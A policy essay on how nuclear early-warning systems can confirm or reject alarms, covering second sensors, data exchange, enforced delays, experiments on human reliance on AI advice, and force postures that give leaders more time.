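Radar may detect a glider too late to confirm an attack before the president's deadline. By the same formula as before, a radar can detect a glider at an altitude of 50 kilometres only from about 800 kilometres away. At an assumed five kilometres a second, the glider crosses that distance in two minutes and 40 seconds. If the total flight took 27 minutes and the radar stood near the target, it would detect the glider after minute 24. The president's deadline was minute 17 in Blair's timetable. Radars further forward might detect the glider earlier, though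 it could steer around them.

The older satellites may detect nothing between the end of the boost and radar detection. The Mitchell Institute (2022), a research group linked to the US Air Force's supporters, states that SBIRS cannot track a glider after it separates because the glider's heat is so faint. Air University (2026) describes radars losing track of gliders as they pass quickly from one field of view to the next, and says that developers therefore rely more on satellites in lower orbits.

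These satellites would fill much of the gap, but they also detect heat. Two infrared systems in different orbits are better than one because they have different viewing angles and perhaps separate processing. They still don't provide a measurement based on different physics. A government that counted a low-orbit satellite as the second source would get earlier but weaker confirmation.

### Fabricated evidence

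Information from outside the warning system helped expose some past false alarms. Today much of such information would reach a command centre as news reports, video or messages, which people can easily fabricate. The Institute for Security and Technology's *About CATALINK* lists AI-generated audio and video among the developments that could destabilise communication between governments.

A fabricated video of an explosion might appear to confirm an attack, and a forged notice of a test launch might persuade officers to dismiss a real attack. If ten news sites repost the same video, an analyst or a model that searches the web may mistake it for ten independent reports.

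The correlation formula gives little protection against an adversary because it only accounts for accidental errors. Someone who wants to cause a false alarm will try to deceive both sources at once. Hays's imagined crisis with Russia begins with months of cyberattacks, including attempts to poison AI training data and manipulate public opinion. If two models were trained on the same poisoned data, the attacker would have created the common-cause error in advance. Separate sensors help because the attacker has to break into both. Outside evidence helps only if officers can trace it to a person or instrument they already know.

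### Separate chains and a false-alarm advocate

The most direct proposal is to process infrared and radar data separately until each has produced its own assessment. Richter and Tom would regard "dual algorithms", one for each type of sensor, as a sign that a country takes dual phenomenology seriously. For the separation to be of much use, the two algorithms would also need separate training data, simulators and computers, and preferably separate developers.

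A command can use fusion to find and track objects and still require separate infrared and radar assessments before it tells the president that an attack is confirmed. Hays similarly writes that fusion software must preserve the indications from independent sensors. Fusion helps with detection because a fused model can detect a missile that is faint in both sets of data, which two separate models might each miss. Separate chains cost more and give officers two results to compare, but the comparison need not be slow, because the infrared assessment will normally be finished minutes before the radar detects anything.

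Sankaran (2019), in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, expects AI to add only small improvements in speed to an already fast warning system. He instead proposes checking alerts with an algorithm that would counter the fear of the moment with arguments that no attack is happening. Developers would train it on past false alarms, and it would examine an alert from perspectives other than the sensor data.

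Training such an algorithm would be difficult because the public record contains only a handful of serious false alarms, and their causes were very different. A learned model would probably do worse than a simple list of checks, such as whether anyone is running a test, whether a foreign government has announced a launch, and where the Sun is in relation to the satellite and the clouds.

A second source could also explain away a real attack. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* recounts how, on 7 December 1941, two American privates detected a formation of more than 50 aircraft approaching Hawaii. One of them tested the radar for a fault and found none. Headquarters said the aircraft were friendly B-17 bombers, a plausible and reassuring explanation that nobody had verified. Within minutes the Japanese attacked Pearl Harbor.

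Sankaran's own examples are not entirely reassuring on this point. In 1983 the US general Leonard Perroots recommended against raising American readiness when Soviet forces went on an unusual alert during a NATO exercise. A presidential advisory board later called the decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed". Perroots had been right without knowing how frightened the Soviet leaders were. An algorithm that recommended restraint every time would be right whenever restraint happened to be correct, but officers would learn nothing from its advice.

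The advocate for the false alarm would therefore be useful only if its case were weaker during a real attack than during a false alarm. Suppose it can find a specific harmless explanation for 80% of false alarms but only 5% of real attacks. When it finds one, the odds of an attack fall by a factor of 16 (0.80 / 0.05). When it finds none, they rise by a factor of 4.75 (0.95 / 0.20). An honest advocate would sometimes strengthen the case that an attack is real, and a command that adopted one would have to accept both results. The advocate should also have to show the test schedule or launch notice it relies on, so that an officer can telephone someone and check.

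### Notices and shared data

A launch notification gives the place and time of a planned launch in advance. In 1995, the Russian radar crew would have been able to identify the Norwegian research rocket they detected if Norway's notice had reached them. A government could lie in a notice to disguise an attack, but a notice of one research rocket from one site would not explain hundreds of missiles from elsewhere. Notices don't help with accidental launches, sensor faults or launches by countries that don't issue them.

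The most ambitious plan for exchanging such information was the US-Russian Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. Its small precedent was a temporary centre that the two countries planned in 1999 in case computers failed at the turn of the millennium. SpaceDaily reported that American officers would give Russian observers missile-warning data there. Nextgov's *U.S., Russia launch joint missile-warning center* (2000) described the Moscow centre as building on that venture's success.

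The White House's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2000) sets out how the permanent centre would have worked. Americans and Russians would have run it jointly, in shifts, and each side would have reported launches that its own satellites and radars detected. A report on a ballistic missile would give the launch time and place, the general type of missile, its compass bearing, and the expected area and time of impact. The two sides would send this in near real time "if possible". Reports would first cover each side's own long-range missiles and most space launches, then shorter-range missiles, and finally other countries' missiles that might threaten either side or cause confusion. The centre would also have stored advance notices, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Its *Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) News* reports that officials hoped to open the notification scheme to other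 countries.

The centre never opened. Under the agreement, it was expected to be operating within a year, but construction could not begin until the two sides had agreed who would be liable for damages. At least two of the obstacles had little to do with missile warning. Aviation Week's *U.S.-Russian missile warning center on hold* cites Admiral James Ellis, then head of Strategic Command, who named cost-sharing and liability among the unresolved issues.

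Even a working centre might have failed at the critical moment. The Cato Institute's paper calls the centre "inherently ineffective" because Russia might not believe American data, and argues for helping Russia improve its own satellites instead. The objection is strong in the case that matters most, when Russian radar indicates an American attack. A report from the American officers that their country had launched nothing would be weak evidence, because they would say the same during a real attack.

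This objection is weaker for routine launches and for third countries' missiles. Over many years, each side could check its own sensors against the other's reports of routine launches, and might find a faulty one before a crisis. Data on a third country's missile are also more believable, since neither side would have an obvious reason to lie about it. The Cato paper itself says that joint centres could help China, India and Pakistan if the United States and Russia supplied the data as outsiders. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, thought that exchanging data on third countries' missiles should someday be possible, even though relations with Russia had become much worse.

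Under the memorandum, neither side would specify which sensors its data came from, which would have limited the centre's value as a second source. This protects secrets, but a Russian officer with an ambiguous radar track would have wanted to know whether a report rested on infrared, radar or both.

### Asking the other side

Leaders can also ask the other country directly. On 11 September 2001, the attack on the Pentagon cut normal military communications with Russia just as American forces were going on higher alert. One link to Moscow still worked, run by a State Department centre dating from 1988, and the Americans used it to explain that the alert was "not directed at Russia", according to Time. The message prevented a possible misunderstanding about an alert, but it didn't have to resolve a missile warning in a few minutes.

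CATALINK is a proposed communication link that would include all nuclear-armed states and keep working during a war. The Nautilus Institute's *Last Chance* (2020) first set it out in detail. Its current developers describe its parts in the Institute for Security and Technology's *The CATALINK Brief* (2026). A leader would type a message into a simple device called the Puck, and software called the Broker would choose a route for it. One route would be a permanent mesh network, in which many stations relay messages and can send them around damaged stations. The designs are open, and each government would build its own devices using suppliers it trusts. The Institute for Security and Technology announced that Switzerland and Germany have promised support through 2027.

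The developers expect the Puck to send text messages "in minutes". In Blair's timetable, the president has eight minutes between joining the call and deciding. If a message took two minutes in each direction, the other side would have four minutes to read the question, find out what had happened and write a reply. That is barely feasible between the United States and Russia, and impossible during a five-minute missile flight between India and Pakistan. The link would be more useful before an alarm, to announce an exercise or explain an alert, or after a single accidental launch.

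A secure link also proves only who sent a message, not that it is true. An attacker could falsely deny the attack, but could not easily fake some other answers. For example, a government that admitted an accidental launch could give the missile's course and expected point of impact, which the recipient could check by radar. All of this is hypothetical for now, as CATALINK's developers are still working on the design and looking for government supporters. The system also needs most nuclear-armed states to adopt it, and ideally all of them.

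### When the second source is silent

If a working radar should already have detected a real missile but hasn't, that is strong evidence of a false alarm. Suppose the radar detects 95% of real attacks by minute 15. If it has detected nothing by then, the odds of an attack fall to about a twentieth of what they were. At minute five, the missile would still be below the horizon, so the lack of a detection is not evidence of a false alarm. Officers should not treat it as reassurance, and it should not count as consent when a deadline passes. A display could make this difference clearer by showing when the radar should detect the missile, rather than just an empty box.

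The hardest case is a radar that has stopped working. Postol (2022), a physicist and critic of missile-defence technology, describes how a nuclear explosion high above the Earth could blind a Russian warning radar by ionising the air, which would then absorb the signal. An attacker might start with such an explosion. But radars and command centres also fail for ordinary reasons. Hayes recalls that two burst water pipes caused significant outages at Strategic Command's headquarters in the winter of 2010–11.

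A radar outage is stronger evidence of an attack the more often outages accompany attacks rather than false alarms. In an invented example, half of real attacks would begin by disabling the radar, which is otherwise out of service 1% of the time. An outage would then multiply the odds of an attack by 50. In the tense month described earlier, this would raise the chance that an alarm was real from 11% to 86%. However, a power failure or a cyberattack might cause both the false alarm and the outage. If 10% of false alarms came with an outage, the odds would rise only fivefold, and the chance to 38%. Officers who treat the outage as independent evidence of an attack could therefore be badly misled by a single fault.

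Other instruments can help explain why a radar has gone silent. The United States has satellite sensors that detect nuclear explosions, so they should record one large enough to blind a radar. If they recorded nothing, a breakdown or sabotage would be more likely. Such an explosion would also be hard to miss from the ground. Postol illustrates this with photographs of the night sky over Honolulu lit up by an American test in space in 1962. Hays warns that modernisation of the detonation sensors has lagged. This is unfortunate because they are one of the few sources that could distinguish an attack on a radar from a failure.

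A command also needs to know promptly when a sensor has failed. SI 534-16 requires units in the regional warning system to report any loss of capability that lasts, or will probably last, more than two minutes, along with the cause and expected repair time. If data lines fail, sensor crews can report by voice. These procedures make officers less likely to assume that a failed sensor is working and has detected nothing.

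The simplest rule would be never to count a silent, late or destroyed source as a confirmation. One objection is that an adversary could then prevent a launch by disabling a single radar. This is a serious problem for a government that depends on firing its silo-based missiles before impact, but a much smaller one for a government whose submarines can respond afterwards. Even without sabotage, keeping the two-source rule during an attack from a nearby submarine would probably mean accepting that the warheads will land before anyone gives an order, because their flight is so short.

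## Delays built into alerts and controls

An enforced delay is a pause or extra step that the system or its procedures impose before an alert, a machine's recommendation or the action that follows can go ahead. A two-source rule, for example, makes people wait for another sensor. Designers can also impose a wait when no new reading is due.

Delaying an alert protects everyone who would have reacted to a false one, but if the alert is true, they all lose time to respond. Delaying a recommendation usually does less harm, because the person deciding can examine the data in the meantime. When an action is delayed, people can prepare for it while they check.

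| Delay | Holds back | Trigger | Length | Who may waive it | What people should do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-action release, US regional missile warning | Alert | Every report in peacetime | Probably a second or two | Site commander, in crisis or war | Notice a slip |
| Second officer, Hawaii since 2018 | Alert | Every public alert or test | Until the second officer agrees | No waiver made public | Validate the message |
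| Delayed advice, in experiments | Recommendation | Every question | 30 seconds in one study | Nobody | Form an answer |
| Judging first, in experiments | Recommendation | Every case | Until the person answers | Nobody | Record an answer |
| US market-wide trading halt | Action | A 7% fall in share prices | 15 minutes | No trader | Read the news, revise orders |

### Pressing twice

SI 534-16 requires operators to press twice to send a regional missile report in peacetime, to reduce inadvertent releases. Hayes warns readers not to confuse this with the two-person rule, since one operator can press both times. The passage he quotes does not require a minimum interval between the two presses or any check by the operator.

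A second press catches slips, such as a hand touching the wrong key. It does much less to catch errors of judgement, because an operator who believes that a false track is real will willingly press again. Habit also weakens the check, since someone who has pressed twice thousands of times may come to treat the two presses as a single movement.

The site commander can waive the second action in a crisis or war, when crews send the most reports. In an invented example, operators begin to send one accidental report for every 1,000 correct ones, and the second action stops nine in ten of the accidental ones. A site sends ten reports a day for 327 peaceful days and 300 a day during a 38-day war. If the commander waives the second action for the war, about 0.3 accidental reports get out in peacetime and 11.4 in wartime, so 97% of them go out in the 10% of the year when the second action is suspended.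 Keeping it in force would cut the wartime number to 1.1.

There is still a good case for the waiver. At two seconds a report, the second action would add only ten minutes of work a day, but reports do not arrive evenly. If 50 tracks appeared at once and one operator had to release them all, the last report would go out 100 seconds later, a third of a five-minute missile flight. An operator in a hurry might also press once and turn to the next track, believing the report had gone. The waiver fits the "assured" approach to regional warning, since crews can cancel a false report but cannot recover the time lost to a late one. The site commander is also well placed to see when the crew is falling behind.

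These arguments support a narrower waiver than the instruction's, which could last through the quiet hours of a long crisis. Software could waive the two-action requirement once a set number of tracks were waiting and restore it when the queue cleared.

SI 534-16 also allows a much stronger hold. If a system fault keeps producing wrong reports, the unit must stop further false data from going out and may disable its own dissemination systems until someone corrects the fault. Disabling them would also stop the unit's true reports, so it is safe only if another site can take over.

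### Hawaii's false missile alert

At 8.07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency warned the whole state by phone, television and radio that a ballistic missile was on its way. The message told people to seek shelter immediately and ended "THIS IS NOT A DRILL".

A supervisor had started a drill during the shift change. The recording he played to the warning officers included "exercise, exercise, exercise", the preface that SI 534-16 prescribes for practice reports, but also "This is not a drill". One officer selected the live alert and clicked "yes" when the software prompted him to confirm that he wanted to send it.

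Hawaii therefore already had a kind of two-action release, and it failed. Whether it could have worked depends on what the officer believed. Next TV's *FCC* reported that a preliminary inquiry by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, could not determine whether he had mistaken the drill for an attack or had known it was a drill and sent the alert by accident. In its final report, the FCC accepted that he thought the threat was real. If so, asking him to confirm was almost useless, and only another person could have stopped him. The Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error* quotes the finding that the state agency did not require a second warning officer to confirm a missile alert. A misunderstanding between the two shift supervisors had also left the drill without enough supervision.

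Hawaii officials confirmed with the US military within about three minutes of the alert that nobody had launched a missile. But according to the FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*, the agency took 13 minutes to post its first authoritative denial on social media and 38 to send a correction through the alert system. It had no plan for correcting a false alarm and no message ready to send. Officials had told residents to expect 12 to 15 minutes between a warning and impact, so many people would have learned of the error only after the missile should have landed. McGinnis (2018), an FCC official, told senators in her testimony, *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, that the delay had made the widespread panic worse.

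Hawaii's own inquiry into the false alert blamed weak management controls and poor software design as well as human factors, according to *FCC, Hawaii Issue Reports on False Alert* from NPSTC, a public-safety communications council. The state's emergency management agency then required two officers to validate every alert and test, and told staff to notify supervisors before drills. It also prepared a correction message and asked its software supplier to separate the test screens more clearly from the live ones.

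The second officer delays true alerts too. If validation takes 20 seconds, it uses 2% to 3% of the 12 to 15 minutes, a short delay for a check by someone who may have heard the recording properly. The prepared correction does not delay true alerts, and with it the agency could have spared people most of the 38 minutes of fear.

### Making people judge first

Designers of AI warning systems can make people examine the evidence before they see the system's answer. Researchers call such steps cognitive forcing functions because they interrupt a quick, habitual response and force the person to think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

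Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of holding back a simulated AI's advice with 199 online workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a substitute. The AI misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw its advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, press a button to see the advice, or wait 30 seconds while a message on the screen said that the AI was processing the image.

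| Choosing the right ingredient | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Correct over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs more than tripled the share of correct answers, a difference in averages of about two-thirds of a standard deviation (effect size 0.66). They also made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but this effect was smaller (0.36). Even with forcing, people did much worse on these questions than those who had no AI.

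Overall accuracy barely changed, which suggests that forcing also made people reject some good advice. The averages imply that when the AI was right, participants were right about 72% of the time if its advice appeared at once and about 67% of the time with forcing. On these rough figures, forcing raises accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by five when the AI is right, so it improves average accuracy only if the AI is wrong in more than about 21% of cases.

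A good filter for routine clutter errs far less often than that, so making crews judge every track first would probably do more harm than good. But nearly all alarms of a nuclear attack are false, and accepting a false one could be catastrophic. A command could therefore let software sort the clutter and withhold its score only on tracks that might lead to a threat conference. Officers would record their own confidence as "no", "medium" or "high" before seeing the score.

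### Whether the results hold up

Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among their three designs, but this does not show that waiting alone works as well as having to answer. Park, Barber and colleagues tested the delay by itself in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy* (2019). In simple visual recognition tasks, slower responses led people to follow a good algorithm more and a bad one somewhat less. In interviews, participants said they used the time to think about the task and compare their own estimates with the algorithm's.

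Some of the effect may come from distrust of slow algorithms. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic but not human predictions* (Evans, 2020) reports seven studies with 1,928 participants, who judged slow algorithms less accurate and were less willing to rely on them. They judged slow human predictions more accurate, apparently because they took effort as a sign of quality in a person but not in a machine. A delay that only made officers distrust the machine would lead them to reject true warnings along with false ones. Telling them that the score is ready but deliberately held back might prevent this. Crews would soon see through a false "processing" message anyway.

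Professionals respond to judging first much as the online workers did, though not always with better results. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. Those who made a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's opinion agreed with it less, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their minds. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. A warning officer who reacted this way could miss corrections from both the AI and colleagues. However, the order made little difference for life-threatening findings, which suggests that professionals may look more carefully when the stakes are high.

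Showing people an AI's answer only when it differs from theirs can hide the errors they share with it. In the most recent test, reported in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), people judged whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In one experiment, 86 participants decided first and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs. Their final accuracy was 93.2%, not significantly different from when the advice appeared at once. Acceptance of wrong advice fell from 2.1% of all decisions to 0.9%. But in another 1.9%, the person had already made the same mistake as the AI, so the system showed nothing and the person didn't look again. In total, people agreed with a wrong AI more often than when its advice appeared at once.

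A warning officer and the machine could make the same error for the same reason, since some harmless events may look like missiles to both. A system that interrupts the officer only when they disagree would miss such errors, because it treats every agreement as confirmation. It would be safer to show the reasons for the machine's answer even when the officer agrees with it.

In two earlier experiments, with 80 and 77 participants, people could ask for advice or a similarity score. Neither option improved overall accuracy. People asked for advice in about a quarter of cases, mostly when they seemed unsure, and then tended to follow it whether or not it was right.

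Other findings are also mixed. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI advice among 373 people judging the risk of psychiatric violence. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested a gentler method, partial explanations, with 264 people solving route puzzles and 210 correcting text. These reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations worked better. Withholding information therefore helps only when it leads people to do useful work they would otherwise have skipped.

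The logic-puzzle study by Swaroop and colleagues includes time pressure, which most of this research lacks. In their second experiment, with 316 participants, people under time pressure relied more on wrong advice that appeared before they had answered. The first experiment, with 159 participants, switched the timer on and off in five-minute blocks. People who had worked under time pressure kept much the same habits after the timer was gone. If warning crews behave similarly, those who always train against the clock may not check carefully even when given an extra minute in a real alarm.

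### The cost of waiting

A delay can slow people down by more than its own length. *Impact of delayed response on Wearable Cognitive Assistance* (2020) found that when a device was slow to give the next instruction, its users also became slower to act on it, and they stayed slower for a while after the device sped up. The radiologists in Fogliato's study, by contrast, took no longer overall when they had to judge first, probably because they were working during the delay, while the device's users were waiting for instructions.

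Very short waits can also lead to errors. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) reviews evidence that people adjust their pace to the machine's, so an almost instant system can hurry them. It also describes how users skimmed when there was too little friction and were burdened when there was too much. The best length depends on the task, so the 30 seconds that Buçinca and colleagues used for photographs of food doesn't show how long the pause should be for an infrared track.

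Participants in Buçinca's study also rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 on a five-point scale compared with 2.64 for immediate advice. They trusted and preferred the forcing designs slightly less, but those differences were not significant. Still, the designs that people preferred and trusted most tended to be those with which they did worst when the AI was wrong. A command that chose its displays based on what operators liked could therefore end up with the least safe one.

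A specialist quoted in *Accepting AI’s Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* (Communications of the ACM) expects people in high-stakes work to accept inconvenience that ordinary consumers would not. The radiologists are a partial counterexample, because those who had to give their own judgement first found the AI less useful. Warning crews can't abandon an official system as consumers can, but they can learn to click through a delay without thinking.

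### Trading halts

Stock exchanges provide the best-measured examples of a mandatory pause under pressure. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index from the previous day's close normally stops trading for 15 minutes. A 13% fall stops it again, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. The 7% rule stopped trading four times in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread.

A much shorter pause appears to have helped on 6 May 2010. Automated selling had driven down the price of a futures contract on the S&P 500 by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. The exchange's software then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover. A single case cannot establish that the pause caused the recovery. Many individual shares kept falling for several minutes because the pause did not apply to them.

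Longer halts have had less encouraging results. *Volume, Volatility, and New York Stock Exchange Trading Halts* (Charles Lee, Mark Ready and Paul Seguin, 1994) compared halts in single shares with similar periods of continuous trading. On the first full day after a halt, trading volume was 230% higher than after the comparison periods, and volatility was 50% to 115% higher. The exchange may have halted the shares with the most confusing news, and matching on price movements cannot fully correct for that. Even so, the result does not support the idea that a pause reliably calms people.

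China's experience in January 2016 was worse. Its new rule halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. On 7 January, prices reached the second limit within about two minutes of trading resuming after the first halt. Many investors had apparently rushed to sell before the market closed. Regulators suspended the rule after four trading days.

Delays in a warning system could cause a similar rush. If officers knew that a higher alert level would lock their controls for several minutes, some might act before the lock took effect. But unlike an exchange, which can stop buyers and sellers together, a warning system can pause only its own side while an incoming missile keeps flying.

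### Objections to a pause

In the sequential test described earlier, a pause adds nothing unless another reading arrives. But people have often failed to use evidence they already had. In 1979 the sensor data contradicted NORAD's display from the beginning, and on the Gettysburg the friendly marking was already on the screen. A pause gives people time to find such evidence, if it exists and they know to look for it.

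Suppose that 60% of false alarms come with visible evidence against them, and that an officer who searches for it finds it after two minutes on average, with search times following an exponential distribution. A one-minute pause would expose 24% of the false alarms, a two-minute pause 38% and a five-minute pause 55%. No pause could expose more than 60%. A pause of any length would expose none if the officer only waited, so the officer needs a task, such as telephoning the sensor site or checking the test schedule.

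An adversary who knows about a delay can also plan around it. How much the adversary gains depends on the missile's flight time: a 30-second hold is about 2% of a 27-minute flight and 10% of a five-minute one. A hold that starts whenever the data look odd is more dangerous, because an attacker can make them look odd on purpose, perhaps repeatedly. Designers can limit this by fixing an end time and preventing the hold from restarting. The attacker gains least if the system delays only a recommendation, since the crew can keep working and report on time without it. Delaying nuclear retaliation is a much larger step, and it depends on forces that can survive the attack.

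The case against delay is strongest in theatre defence. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had one minute to act, and a 30-second hold would have used half of it. The hold might have saved the aircraft, but the crew could have died if the threat had been real. A commander can reduce this conflict by sounding the siren immediately and briefly holding only the interceptor, and only when the target could be a friendly aircraft. The commander would still have to decide how much extra risk the battery should take to protect an aircraft that might be friendly.

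## Removing the need to decide before impact

A Patriot crew may die if it waits too long, but a president under nuclear attack can have more room to wait because part of the American arsenal would survive. The deadline in Blair's timetable depends on force posture as well as on sensors and flight time. Force posture means which weapons a country keeps, how ready they are, and how its leaders plan to command and use them.

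A small change to the formula for the decision window shows the effect. Replace the flight time F with L, the time from the enemy's launch until an attack destroys the weapons, the links to them or everyone who may order their use, whichever comes first. The window is then

W = L − a − e

For missiles in silos, L is the flight time and W is 16 minutes, as before. Submarines at sea could survive for weeks. Lewis, in *Reframing the Nuclear De-Alerting Debate*, puts the launch process at two minutes for ICBMs and 12 for submarine missiles. If the submarines and the leaders who command them survived for one day, the window would be 1,440 − 1 − 12 = 1,427 minutes, nearly 24 hours. But if a missile from a nearby submarine killed the president and cut off every successor at minute ten, L would be ten for the whole arsenal, because nobody could give the order to launch even though the American submarines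 were intact.

### Retaliating after the attack

Riding out an attack means absorbing it and ordering a response afterwards. In *The End of Nuclear Warfighting*, Blair, Sleight and Foley (2018) propose a "deterrence-only" strategy that would make this easier. They argue that neither Russia nor China has a strong reason of its own to attack the United States, and that a fairly small number of survivable weapons would deter both. Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, which published the plan, puts the number at 650 deployed weapons, a cut of two-thirds.

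Leaders who waited would learn whether warheads had exploded, which they cannot learn from any classifier in advance. If an ICBM alarm were false, they would know by about minute 30.

The idea also has some support from people who want a stronger arsenal. Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, list it among the possible answers to short warning, with missiles on roads and railways instead of in silos. They warn that it means accepting many American deaths, and perhaps the loss of the leadership, before responding. But launching on warning would not save people from missiles already in flight, and could at most destroy weapons the attacker had held back.

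The ability to ride out an attack depends heavily on submarines. The Cato Institute (2013) argued that no adversary could destroy all American submarines and that there would be time to adjust if that changed. Machine learning might make them more vulnerable. Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that software able to reliably find submerged missile submarines could erode confidence in retaliation. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* raises a similar concern about constant monitoring of land and air forces.

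However, an attacker would have to find nearly all the submarines at once. Suppose there are ten at sea and the attacker can track each with 90% reliability, independently of the others. The chance of tracking all ten together is about 35%, so at least one would probably escape. A breakthrough that exposed every submarine in the same way would remove that protection, because the chances would no longer be independent.

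### Ending launch on warning without disarming the missiles

A government could also keep its missiles ready but rule out firing them before impact. Natalie Montoya and R. Scott Kemp proposed this in 2023 for America's silo-based missiles. Adam Lowther and Derek Williams summarise and dispute their case in *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option*, published in War on the Rocks. Montoya simulated Russian attacks on the 400 missiles and found that at least 100, and possibly 200, would survive.

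Such a policy needs no new equipment. Officers would stop presenting launch before impact as an option, and a president facing a false alarm would gain as much time as under a full ride-out strategy. Missiles that survived a real attack could still launch within minutes of an order.

No outsider can verify the promise, and any president can reverse it during a telephone call. Lowther and Williams therefore think that the United States could prove its commitment only by taking the missiles off alert. But the lack of verification also has an advantage for the promise's supporters, because a Russian planner could never be certain that the silos would still be full when an attack arrived. Some of the deterrent effect that Harold Brown described in 1970 would therefore remain.

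### Ordering now and firing later

*A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (Winnefeld, 2019) proposes letting a president give the order to retaliate before impact but having the forces wait a few hours before carrying it out. Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD, calls this "decide under attack". Submarines, bombers already in the air and any surviving land-based missiles would hold the order. If the warning proved false, the president would cancel the order. If the attack was real and killed the president, the forces would carry it out.

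With a three-hour hold, an order given at minute 17 would take effect at minute 197. If nothing had exploded by minute 30, the president would have 167 minutes to cancel. After a real attack, a surviving president could use the same time to change the response. Winnefeld would still allow an immediate launch if the president was certain. After watching many exercises, he thinks the president is far more likely to be uncertain.

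*Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to machine learning. It describes a hypothetical sergeant in 2028 who must report an alert within two minutes but cannot see the raw data behind the software's answer. Under Winnefeld's plan, he could report on time and keep checking, because a correction half an hour later would still come in time. A president could also ready the missiles but keep the bombers on the ground to avoid alarming the other side.

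The plan fails if a president orders a delayed strike on a false warning and the cancellation then does not get through. Winnefeld considers this extremely unlikely because it requires several separate failures at once. Suppose a president ordered a delayed strike on a false warning once a century, and communications failed during one delay in 1,000. A mistaken strike would then occur about once in 100,000 years. But Falcone and colleagues point out that one attacker could fake the warning and then disrupt communications. If one in ten of these false warnings came from an attacker who then blocked the cancellation, a mistaken strike would occur about once in 1,000 years.

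Presidents might also give the order more readily if they thought they could cancel it. But if a hold stopped 99% of mistaken orders, presidents would have to give 100 times as many of them to bring the danger back to what it was without the hold, so this is a smaller worry than sabotage.

### Taking weapons off alert

De-alerting adds physical work before a weapon can fire, for example by storing warheads apart from their missiles. American bombers have not stood daily nuclear alert since 1991, and their crews would also have to bring weapons out of storage and load them first. If the work takes longer than checking an alarm, a mistaken order cannot do immediate harm, whoever gives it.

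Global Zero (2018), a group that campaigns for the abolition of nuclear weapons, proposed an executive agreement between the United States and Russia to take their nuclear forces off alert, followed by a worldwide agreement. But in a crisis, both sides might rush to put their weapons back on alert. Suppose each side has 400 missiles to restore and a team can restore one an hour. A side with 40 teams would finish in ten hours, when a side with 20 teams would be halfway through. The faster side might be tempted to strike, and the slower side would have reason to start restoring its missiles at the first sign of trouble.

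If a country took its missiles off alert but kept some submarines at sea and ready to fire, a rival would be much less tempted to attack before the missiles were back on alert, because the submarines could still retaliate. De-alerting would be much riskier for a country without such submarines.

Lowther and Williams raise a different problem, which is that disabling missiles would let Russia destroy them with fewer warheads. Russia has to fire everything at once at missiles that might launch at any moment. If the missiles were disabled, it could fire, use satellites to see which silos had survived, and fire again at those. If each warhead had a 50% chance of destroying a silo, attacking 400 silos with two warheads each would take 800 warheads and leave about 100 missiles. Attacking in two waves would leave about as many missiles but take only 600 warheads.

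This is a good argument against disabling the missiles, but a weaker one against keeping them ready and waiting for impact. After the first wave, about 200 missiles would remain and nobody would doubt that the attack was real. The president could launch them before the second wave arrived.

### A second official's consent

Blair (2020) writes in *Loose Cannons* that a president appears able to "steamroll" the nuclear forces into obeying an order whatever his state of mind. Requiring the vice-president or the secretary of defense to agree would guard against a rash order.

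Requiring a second official to agree would reduce the time available for the decision. If reaching and briefing that official took two of the president's seven minutes, five would remain. Blair noted elsewhere that senior officials have sometimes failed to join the emergency conference in time. If the law named no substitute, a missing official's absence would prevent the president from acting. If the law let the president proceed alone, the check would lapse in the sort of emergency where a false alarm is most dangerous.

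Requiring a second official's consent would also protect less against a false alarm than against a reckless president. Both officials would hear the same briefing, so they would often make the same mistake. Blair also describes pressure on the president from a system of plans and alert forces with "momentum of its own" that could carry a president along, and a second official would be under the same pressure. The rule would work better with a later deadline, because an official with hours to decide could ask for the data or call someone outside the conference.

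### The case for prompt launch

In 2018 Congress ordered a study of ways to give the president more time. The House of Representatives had wanted it to examine reducing the role of launch under attack, but a compromise with the Senate widened the subject to decision time for all nuclear forces. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019) recommended keeping the ability to launch promptly and identified three uses for it: restoring deterrence after an enemy's nuclear strike, destroying enemy weapons before their use, and firing American weapons before an attack destroyed them or cut off command.

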